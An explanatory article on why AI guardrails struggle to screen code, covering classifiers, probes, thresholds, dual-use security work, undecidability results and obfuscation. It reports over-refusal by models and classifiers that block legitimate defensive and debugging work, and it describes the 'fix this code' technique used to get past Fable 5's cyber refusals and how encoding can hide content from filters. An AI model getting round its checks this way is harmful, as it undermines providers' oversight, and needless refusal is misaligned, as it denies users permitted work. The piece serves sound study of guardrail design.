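# Why code is hard for AI guardrails to screen, in prompts and in answers

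## How guardrails read text, and what makes code different

A guardrail is an automated check that can block, reroute or flag an AI model's prompts, answers or actions. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use guardrails to stop people from using the models to cause harm and, more recently, to catch the models' own mistakes. Most guardrails work on text. A second model, often a smaller one, reads what the user wrote or what the main model produced and classifies it as allowed or disallowed under a written policy. Code goes through the same checks as prose because it also reaches a language model as a string of characters.

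### The layers around a model

The innermost layer is the model's own training. Developers reward the model for declining certain requests, so the same network produces both answers and refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes training the model to help with most dual-use security work, which serves both defence and attack, but to refuse unauthorised destructive actions against other people's systems. Such training has improved a good deal, but models still comply with some requests they should refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the preparations for a stronger model, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity tests built on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

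Classifiers sit outside the main model and score text or actions as allowed or disallowed. One may check the prompt before the model answers, and another may check the answer as it appears. Some developers use an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with its prompt. A flagged request can be sent to another model instead of being refused. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of the two models, describes classifiers that route requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user of the switch. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The monitor around GPT-5.3-Codex has two tiers. A fast classifier decides only whether text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns it a category, ranging from low-risk dual use to outright harmful action.

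An activation probe does a similar job from inside the language model. As the model processes a text, it turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later parts of the network operate on. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the words. The main model computes them anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones did about as well as a full language model prompted to do the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This makes probes attractive as a first filter. SC Media reported that Fable 5 launched with a probe that screened everything and a classifier that made the final decision on whatever the probe flagged.

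Many coding assistants now work as agents, which open files, install software and run programs by issuing tool calls, or requests to carry out actions. This adds another point of control, because a guardrail can inspect a tool call before it takes effect. A classifier does this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra covers the model's reasoning as well as its actions and can stop a task midway. OpenAI applied this monitoring to all tool-using work in the public deployment and acknowledged that it took significant computing power.

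In the last layer, providers keep records and later search them for misuse that the faster checks missed, especially misuse spread over many requests that each look innocent. Anthropic retains all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar strength for 30 days to find both misuse and false alarms. OpenAI tracks risk by account, with strikes that can lead to expert review and a ban. Some of this review is now automated. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had Claude assess each of its own conversations straight after responding and give it a priority score for human review. At a setting that flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between the two automated methods, not the share of real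 misuse caught. Later review also cannot take back an answer, so it can only limit what the same person does next.

### From text to a decision

The arithmetic is easiest to see in the simplest kind of probe. Write *x* for the activations of one token and *w* for a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives each token a number. It then averages those numbers over the whole text and squashes the result into a range from 0 to 1:

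score = σ(average of *w*·*x* over all tokens + *b*)

Here σ is the squashing function and *b* is a constant. Developers find *w* and *b* by taking examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless and adjusting both values until the scores come close to the labels. The formula contains no rule about malware or theft, so a high score means only that the text resembles the harmful examples in the features that the main model happens to represent.

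Other classifiers are language models that read a policy along with the text and write out a decision, sometimes after reasoning about it. It is unclear whether the reasoning helps. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a 395-million-parameter classifier that reads the text in a single pass performed about as well as a far larger reasoning model. Either the usual tests are too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, or nobody had established that moderation needs it.

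To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, and the guardrail acts on every text that scores above it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, based the threshold for one of their systems on how many refusals they would tolerate, setting it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI instead set a minimum detection rate for the first tier of its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor, which had to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. A guardrail can also use two thresholds. In a design that Kramár and colleagues tested, a text with a low probe score passes, a text with a high score triggers the guardrail, and only the texts in between go to a language model, which takes more compute. Sending 8% of the texts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe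 or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

This kind of routing depends on a guardrail's confidence matching its accuracy, so that when it reports 95% confidence, it is right about 95% of the time. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UniGuard* by running public guardrail models on formats unlike their training data. Every model had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on at least one of these formats.

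Four measures describe how often a guardrail errs. The counts below are invented, for a guardrail that screens 10,000 requests.

| Invented counts | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guardrail blocks or flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. More than half of the flagged items in this example are harmless, even though the guardrail flags only 1% of harmless items, because harmless items far outnumber harmful ones.

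If the developer lowers the threshold, both numbers in the "flagged" column tend to rise, so recall improves but more harmless work gets blocked. Providers sometimes accept that trade-off deliberately by adding a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they block in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this band wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. OpenAI likewise put recall ahead of precision in the second tier of its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor. The monitor reached 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision on user prompts, and 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision on the model's answers, so about three in four flagged answers were outside the target categories. OpenAI had filled that test with borderline cases and with jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, so the figures don't represent normal traffic.

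### Code as text

Code is text whose meaning is what it does when it runs. Programmers write it in formal languages such as Python, whose grammar is strict enough for a machine to follow exactly. In prose, a small change of wording usually makes a small change in meaning, and a classifier that learns from resemblance relies on roughly this pattern. In code, however, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in one line may make a program charge a customer twice, while renaming every variable leaves its behaviour unchanged.

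A code file also holds more than instructions. Programmers add comments, which are notes for human readers. The machine skips them when it runs the program, but a text classifier processes them along with everything else. Programs use data, such as a table of postcodes, and configuration, the settings that specify which folder to open or which server to contact. Data and configuration are often in separate files, so someone who reads only the program could understand every line and still not know where it sends its results.

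Software is also long. A question to a chatbot may take two sentences, while one early use of Fable 5 that Anthropic reported was a migration across a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe. An agent does not read all of such a codebase at once, but it can easily read many files in one session, and length interferes with scoring. If 50 tokens out of 100,000 reveal a problem, they make up 0.05% of the average in the formula above, and the other tokens can outweigh them.

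When Kramár and colleagues prepared their probes for real use, they found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones, and that training on long prompts raised the cost more than tenfold. One of their remedies was to use the highest score of any single token instead of an average, so that a short harmful passage still counts in a long document. This made the probe more accurate on long prompts, but every extra line in a harmless file is still another chance for an innocent phrase to score high.

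Another reason they chose cyberattacks as their test case is that harmful requests in this field look very much like requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat like ordinary programming questions, which are even more common. A probe therefore has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that share most of their vocabulary.

### Four places where code meets a guardrail

Code can reach a guardrail when a user pastes it into a prompt. For example, a user might paste in a function that adds up an invoice, along with the error message it produced, and ask why the total is a penny out. A prompt classifier then receives the code alongside the user's own question.

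An agent also gets code from the files it reads. For example, if a user tells it to update an online shop, it might open the project's instructions and list of software libraries to find out which versions the shop uses. The user may never have looked at those files, and strangers may have written some of them. The model reads them too, so a check limited to what the user typed would miss them.

The model also writes programs, such as a short script that renames holiday photographs by date. This code is all or part of the answer, so a classifier on answers can score it as it appears, before anyone runs it. At that point the user can still read it or throw it away.

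There is less chance to reconsider a command that an agent runs, because its effects begin at once. After changing the online shop, for example, the agent runs the project's tests to check whether anything has broken. The command may be only two words long, but it can run thousands of lines of code. To prevent any harm, a guardrail has to act before the command runs.

The same harmful purpose can appear as a direct request, a step in an agent's log or a message between two agents, and Pham and colleagues found that guardrails trained on one format often fail on the others. A model specialised in agents' logs did best on those logs but worse on tests with custom written policies, while one specialised in policy violations did well on policy tests but failed on the logs. The team then rendered 1,000 safety cases as prompts, answers, conversations and two kinds of agent log, and trained a small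 guardrail on all the versions together. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a 100-point scale, rose by an average of 45 points across three tests in unfamiliar formats. The cases came from general safety collections, not from programming, so the experiment leaves open how large the gap is for code. It does show that a good score on chat prompts is a poor guide to how the same guardrail will handle an agent's commands.

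In all four places, a guardrail screening code has to determine what the code does, what it is for, and who authorised it. For a ten-line script that deletes every file in a folder older than 90 days, that means working out which folder it will delete files from on the machine where it runs, whether anyone can recover them, whether the purpose is to free disk space or destroy records, and who authorised the deletion. For security work that can do serious damage, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful cases lies in the context, namely "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

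## Defence and attack can use the same code

A company worried about weak passwords can run a program that tries to guess them, then ask the staff whose passwords it guessed to pick better ones. A thief who has stolen the company's password file can run the same program on it. Code is dual-use when it can serve both defence and attack, depending on who runs it, on what, and with whose permission. Much security software is dual-use, because the people who protect a system have to find its weaknesses before attackers do.

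When the same text could serve a defender or an attacker, a classifier that sees only that text cannot tell which of them is asking. A better classifier would not help, because identical inputs get the same score. This is a problem only if the guardrail needs to know who is asking.

### How far the argument reaches

The same code may be much more useful to one side than to the other. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. A hospital could conceivably use it to rehearse recovering from an attack, but it has safer ways to do that. A provider can therefore refuse to write ransomware for anyone, without needing to know who is asking, because defenders lose very little. Anthropic applies this reasoning in its policy for Fable 5, which treats every security capability as dual-use to some degree but prohibits those that help attackers far more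 than they help defenders.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) breaks this comparison into five ratings. Security experts rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage the attack could do, how much expertise the answer shows, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. They ignore the user's stated purpose. For example, searching a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and searching it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing code to exploit those flaws contributes much more, and running that code against targets completes most of the attack.

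The team also compared two almost identical requests for help making a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a network device. Both requests fall in the same class under three established frameworks for describing attacks, but the experts rated the Windows request as less risky, less technically demanding and more common among legitimate users. A request's content can therefore be good evidence of the balance between harm and benefit even when it is poor evidence of intent. These ratings are expert judgements, though, and the experts sometimes disagreed. The team had no automatic way to produce the ratings, and rating requests one at a time misses an attack spread over several requests.

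A classifier can sometimes use other evidence about the code's purpose, such as the user's explanation, the project's documentation or the earlier conversation. But an attacker can write a reassuring explanation as easily as a defender can. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions and differed only in its opening words.

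Honestly explaining a request can also make a model more likely to refuse it. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed how three models from 2024 responded to 2,390 prompts from legitimate defensive work at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned the user's authorisation or defensive role, against 11.6% of the others. They also refused prompts containing words such as "exploit" almost three times as often as prompts without them. The team suggests that the models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them. Newer models may behave quite differently, but they still face the problem that a false claim of authorisation can be worded exactly like a true one.

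Evidence from outside the conversation is harder to fake. A provider can check who a user is and what work they do before loosening the guardrails, which is known as verified access. It can also look at the account's past activity. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, argue that because agents cannot reliably verify authorisation, they should also consider what kind of system they are acting on. The argument about text still holds, but it applies to one kind of guardrail, not to everything a provider can do.

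A provider can also judge a request by uplift rather than intent. Uplift is what the model's answer would add to the tools an attacker already has. If a free scanner already finds a flaw, hiding it from a model's users protects nobody and slows down the people who would repair it. If only the newest model can find the flaw, its answer could give an attacker something unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic uses this test for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. It considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities that many other models can find, and it aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that those models can't find.

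Judging uplift doesn't require knowing who is asking, but a classifier can't do it from the text alone, because uplift depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021. A model that found it that December, before any other tool, would have given attackers a serious advantage, but the same output adds nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. A classifier that screens the prompt also has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before the main model has looked for it. Screening the answer instead helps, but the classifier would still need to know what other models would have found in the same code.

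### The "fix this code" case

A dispute over uplift took Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks in June 2026. Anthropic had released it on June 9 together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to a few trusted partners. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5's guardrails and found a way round them.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to review the researchers' report, and her *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed public description of it. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They told three models, Opus, Mythos and Fable 5, to look for security problems in all of this code. Fable 5 declined, but it complied when they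 asked for a fix instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the fixes.

The finding reached the US government within days. Amazon told Anthropic about it, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials. On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. That evening the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, which required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use them, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality,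 so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing an evaluation of the risks the models now presented (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, had told Congress that the government had based the controls on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

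The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the technique had unlocked. Officials said it gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that it had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic denied this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, described a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris's description also includes the planted flaws, which a model could not have known from public records.

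By the end of June, Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On this evidence, the technique gave attackers no advantage over tools already available.

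Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, and many outside experts took a similar view. *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, published by CyberScoop, covers an open letter in which dozens of security professionals argued that models of the Mythos class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris noted that these colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The government's position is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the letter imposing the controls gave no specific details of the security concern.

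The two sides may also have been comparing different things. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The official was judging everything the underlying model can do, whereas Anthropic tested only what Amazon's technique got out of it, so both could be right. A bypass that opened up a wide range of the model's abilities would make the official's judgement relevant to Fable 5, but Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had discovered one.

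### Why a repair reveals the flaw

Suppose an online shop shows an order to anyone who enters its number, without checking that the order is theirs. The repair is a line that compares the customer on the order with the logged-in customer. Anyone who reads both the old and new versions can see what was missing, even if they never asked for a list of security problems. Kahn (2026) made the same point about Fable 5 in *‘Fix this code’*, noting that the model had to find the vulnerabilities to repair them, so an attacker could use the process to spot them. The problem is older than AI, and Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a published security patch.

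Code that tests a repair can also demonstrate the original flaw. To check the shop's new line of code, a programmer might write a test that requests another customer's order and confirms that the shop blocks the request. On the old version, the same test would display the order. This may be why Moussouris describes scripts that test patches while Anthropic describes code that demonstrates an exploit, though neither has confirmed that these were the same output.

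A policy that blocks requests to review code for flaws but allows requests to fix it still gives out much of the information a review would contain. A review lists the flaws, while someone who receives a repair may have to work out which changes concern security. A repair also leaves the user with safer code. These differences make repairs better for defenders on balance, but an attacker can discard the safer code and keep the information. A provider that blocks both requests obstructs ordinary debugging, and one that allows both gives up control over who can search for flaws.

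Anthropic chose to block more requests, and trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce these mistakes.

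Before this change, Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. Taken literally, the first claim conflicts with Anthropic's result, since the new classifier blocks the technique almost every time. The two accounts are consistent on the harm to defence, because the classifier also raises more false alarms during debugging, which affects the developers Moussouris was worried about. If a meaningful fix must stop attackers without blocking repairs, the 99% figure doesn't show that Anthropic has found one. It measures how often the classifier catches one technique, not how well it distinguishes an attacker's request for a repair from a developer's.

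Moussouris and Anthropic also disagree about whether the episode was a bypass. Moussouris says that asking a model to fix code, explain the fix and test it is not a bypass, because defenders need models to do this. Anthropic calls it a minor bypass that gave access only to routine defensive work. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Fable 5 did something its guardrails were set to prevent, and both think that what it did was useful to defenders.

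### Four categories and a safety margin

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the policy behind its cybersecurity classifiers. The policy sorts requests into four categories, shown here with two of its examples for each. A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Why requests belong there | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
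|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | They offer much more to attackers than to defenders, are openly criminal, or could do extreme harm | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | They could do great harm but are part of security professionals' daily work | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
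| Low-risk dual use | They usually serve defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | They improve security with little or no chance of abuse | Debugging; installing security patches | Allow |

The policy draws on all three answers to the argument about text. It prohibits requests where attackers gain far more than defenders. Whether high-risk work is acceptable depends on who is asking and with what authorisation. The classifiers cannot establish either, so they block this work for everyone for now. The policy classes a search for vulnerabilities by uplift, as low-risk if other widely available models would easily find the flaw and high-risk if they would not.

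The safety margin explains why the classifiers block so much low-risk work, and even some benign work. The margin catches dangerous requests that happen to score too low, and Anthropic also uses it against deliberate attempts to get round the classifiers. A technique that gets a request slightly past the threshold is likely to unlock something probably harmless, and reaching the requests Anthropic most wants to block would take a much stronger technique.

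Anthropic says the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, fall within this margin or only slightly beyond it. Amazon's researchers had bypassed a refusal that Anthropic considered a precaution against something unlikely to be dangerous. That supports the company's claim that the bypass did little harm. But it also means that when Fable 5 refused to review a developer's code, the request was probably not dangerous. The categories describe what Anthropic considers harmful, and are only a rough guide to what its classifiers will allow.

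### Cases that strain the categories

Anthropic lists reverse engineering of malware as benign but prohibits modifying or debugging malware. Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program operates, often without the code its author wrote. Defenders do it to learn what a piece of malware does and how to detect it. The distinction makes sense because reverse engineering gives the user an explanation, while modifying or debugging gives them more effective malware.

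In practice the two kinds of work overlap. An analyst whose malware sample crashes may need to fix it to see what it does, and that is debugging malware even if the analyst works on an isolated machine and deletes the result. A thorough explanation of a faulty sample could help its author as well as a defender. Debugging in general is benign under the policy, so a classifier has to recognise that a program is malware before it can apply the right rule. As a possible refinement for such dual-use work, Linder and colleagues suggest treating advice differently from carrying out an action for the user. That would help when an agent is about to run something, but it would help less when the user can copy the code and run it elsewhere.

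Requests to repair ordinary software are also hard to classify because the category depends on what is wrong with the code. The policy counts fixing "simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as benign, finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk dual use, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss as high-risk. A developer who asks a model to fix a file may not know which of these the work will involve, and the classifier cannot determine it from the request. The main model may have to do most of the work before anyone can tell.

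The prohibited category has difficult cases too. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in it, such as exfiltration, which means moving data out of its owner's control without permission. A security team may imitate a data theft to test whether its alarms go off. Anthropic still prohibits help with exfiltration because the potential harm is high and real attacks often involve it. This rule is easier to apply than one that depends on authorisation, but it hinders defenders more than a ban on ransomware does. Anthropic says it may add items to the category or remove them as it learns more.

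A block can also reveal information about the code. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described what it called guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. Its *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* says that guardrails meant to keep models from helping attackers "can signify issues that defenders can interpret and act on". A developer whose ordinary work on a file triggers a block may therefore have reason to look at that file more closely. With a safety margin as wide as Fable 5's, however, many blocks will be false alarms, and the developer would still have to check whether the file contains a flaw.

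## What a program does need not show in its text

Programs that look alike often behave alike, but no programming language guarantees it. This makes code harder to screen with a text classifier, which learns from resemblance. Each of these three Python functions takes a list of whole numbers and returns a single number.

```python
def a(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result = result + n
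    return result

def b(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return numbers[0] + b(numbers[1:])

def c(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result = n
    return result
```

Given the list 2, 3, 5, function `a` keeps a running total and returns 10. Function `b` also returns 10, but it has no loop. It adds the first number to the total of the others, which it gets by calling itself on the shorter list. Function `c` is nearly a copy of `a`, but it replaces the result at each step instead of adding to it, so it returns the last number, 5. Function `a` therefore behaves like `b`, even though its text is closer to that of `c`. The exception is long lists, where `b` fails because Python normally stops a function that calls itself about a thousand levels deep.

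A program's text can show far less of what it does. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, describes a machine with only three instructions: add one, subtract one, and jump to another line if a value is zero. A program for this machine adds two numbers by repeatedly subtracting one from the second and adding one to the first until the second reaches zero, though nothing in its text looks like a sum.

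A capable language model could work out what examples as short as these do. Longer programs are harder, and running them doesn't establish everything they can do. If a calendar program plays a tune on its user's birthday, someone who tests it on another day won't hear it. The tester can try more dates and run the program for longer, but has to stop at some point, and the program may do something new one step later.

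### Why no procedure can judge every program

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever, a question known as the halting problem. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own text and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would loop forever if the answer was "finishes" and stop if the answer was "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

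In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this from whether a program finishes to its behaviour in general. Under Rice's theorem, for any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property, unless all programs have it or none do.

The proof turns a checker for behaviour into a checker for halting. Suppose a perfect checker exists for a harmless property, such as printing the word "hello". To find out whether a program P ever finishes, we can write a new program that runs P with its output discarded and then prints "hello". The new program prints the word exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer also settles whether P halts, which Turing showed no program can do for every P. The same construction works for other properties if printing "hello" is replaced with a behaviour that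 has the property. If a program that does nothing already has the property, we use a behaviour that lacks it and reverse the checker's answer.

Rice's version is about the results that programs return, but a guardrail also has to catch programs that do damage without returning anything. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove the same thing for the actions a program performs while it runs, such as commands to a device or calls to the operating system.

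Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had applied the same kind of reasoning to malware to show that no detector can always tell from a program's text whether it is a virus. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by putting a copy of itself, possibly altered, into them. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects others only if the detector labels it harmless. The detector would be wrong either way, because the program would infect nothing if labeled a virus and would infect others if labeled harmless.

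Cohen used a similar argument to show that no procedure can always tell whether two variants of a program are equivalent. A screen therefore cannot rely on a list of known malware to recognise every rewritten copy. Cohen's definition of a virus even covers compilers, the tools that turn source code into runnable programs, because a compiler can compile a new version of itself. Someone with a perfect account of a program's behaviour would still have to decide whether that behaviour was legitimate.

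### What the theorems leave open

No screen can judge every possible program correctly. Amer and colleagues consider a language model that can produce any text. A guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some procedure can decide which outputs the policy forbids. No procedure can do this for a policy about what programs do, so every guard enforcing such a policy misjudges infinitely many outputs. A guard that lets no forbidden output through must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

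A guardrail can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still rarely make a mistake in use, as Amer and colleagues show with a simple construction. For any pattern of use, some finite list of texts accounts for 99.9% of it. A guardrail that passes the permitted texts on that list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of the time. But building it requires knowing which texts on the list are permitted, and no single procedure can work that out for every list. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for real guardrails, but it doesn't help anyone build an accurate one.

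Real computers also have limited memory, so strictly speaking the theorems don't apply to them. A machine with finitely many states must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, a checker could run any program until one of these happened. But a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, an example Evans uses, has 2 to the power of 131,072 possible states, which is too many for this to be practical.

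A time limit helps more. If the rule only forbids certain operations in a program's first million steps, a checker can run the program for that long and look. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that for some programs, a checker that never errs must spend about as long as the limit itself. The paper also gives a harmless example of a program that nobody can yet certify as safe. The program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one. Certifying it as safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture that every such number is the sum of two primes, which was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026.

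Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple imaginary machine, and 1.6% of them performed the forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle also tested checkers on programs written to defeat them. Seven checkers that needed little computation, including one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, each failed on the program written against it at every time limit tested. Only the checker that ran the program for the full time was right. Random strings of instructions are a poor stand-in for software that people write, so the percentages don't apply to real code, though programs made hard to check on purpose probably still differ in this way from those that are hard to check by accident.

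An attacker's deliberate search also makes average accuracy a poor guide to risk. Amer and colleagues write α for the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ for the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ for the smallest loss this causes. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ

whatever the error rate in ordinary use. With invented numbers, if one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and does a million dollars of damage, the expected loss is at least $50 per use. The guard might still be almost flawless on everyone else's requests.

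A developer who cannot accept missed attacks can block everything the screen is unable to judge. Linux does something like this with eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of the operating system. It admits only programs it can prove safe. This approach causes false alarms, which Pérez-Acle measured for a very crude rule that rejected any program containing the forbidden operation, even in a part that would never run. Among all possible programs for a tiny machine with three states, the rule passed 71.9% of the safe ones. With five states, it passed only 47.3%. A better rule would pass more safe programs, since an exact answer is possible for machines this small. In 1984, Cohen suggested that defenders might tolerate many false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number of viruses.

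*The Two Boundaries* (2026) goes further, arguing from Rice's theorem that the gap between what AI agents can do and what behavioural checks can govern is not an engineering failure, and that safety should rest on how a system is built, with such checks as an extra layer. The theorem supports this where a single failure would be disastrous and only a guarantee will do. It doesn't show that the remaining risk is large in other settings, because it has no bearing on how often errors occur. Some exact guarantees also remain possible. For example, a monitor that observes every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions without predicting anything.

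### Unreadable text in ordinary code

Obfuscation means rewriting a program or message so that it is hard to understand but has the same effect. Malware authors use it to avoid detection, and software companies use it to make their products harder to copy. Other operations, done for different reasons, also make text hard for a person to read.

| Operation | What it does | How to recover the original |
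|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Writes the same content in different symbols | Apply a public standard in reverse |
| Compression | Removes repetition to save space | Run the matching decompression program |
| Encryption | Scrambles content with a secret key | Use the right key |
| Minification | Strips spaces and comments from a program and shortens its names | The program runs as it is, but the original names and comments are gone |
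| Obfuscation | Disguises how a program or message works | Analyse it, since no standard reverses every disguise |

Encryption hides content from anyone without the key, but an obfuscated program still has to run on its user's machine. The user therefore has everything needed to work out what the program does, though this may take a long time. An encoded payload is content stored in another representation, which a program must decode before anyone can read or run it. Encoding hides nothing from someone who knows the standard. Encoded payloads can be harmless, such as a company's logo inside a web page.

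Attackers use all these operations, but blocking any text that a classifier can't read would also stop a great deal of normal work. Programmers often put small images directly into a web page, and the usual encoding represents every three bytes as four printable characters, so a 30-kilobyte logo becomes 40,000 unreadable characters. The certificate that proves a website's identity is commonly a text file of similarly encoded data. Anyone who writes software to open compressed files needs compressed samples to test it on, including damaged ones, and may store them as text next to the tests. Packaged web code is perhaps the most common case. Before publishing a site, developers run a tool that merges many files into one, removes the comments and shortens names to a letter or two. The result can be a single line thousands of characters long, and a developer with a broken page may well paste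 it into a chatbot.

Decoding the text before screening it is more promising. This works for public encoding standards, and Cunningham and colleagues, who developed Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's guardrails against jailbreaks, note that many disguised answers can be understood without seeing the prompt. But the guardrail has to recognise which standard applies, decoded material can contain another encoded layer, and encrypted content can't be read without its key. If the decoded material is a program, the guardrail still has to judge the program's behaviour from its text. It also cannot always predict whether a program will unpack hidden code and run it, a problem that a review of malware analysis by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists as undecidable.

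A ban on unreadable text would also miss some attacks, because an attack can be disguised in ordinary words.

### Limits on filtering language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, were among the first to apply these limits to language models. They observe that a model's input and output can contain programs, so by Rice's theorem no filter on either can reliably identify programs with forbidden behaviour. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have bounded inputs and memory, so they add an argument that holds for texts of limited length.

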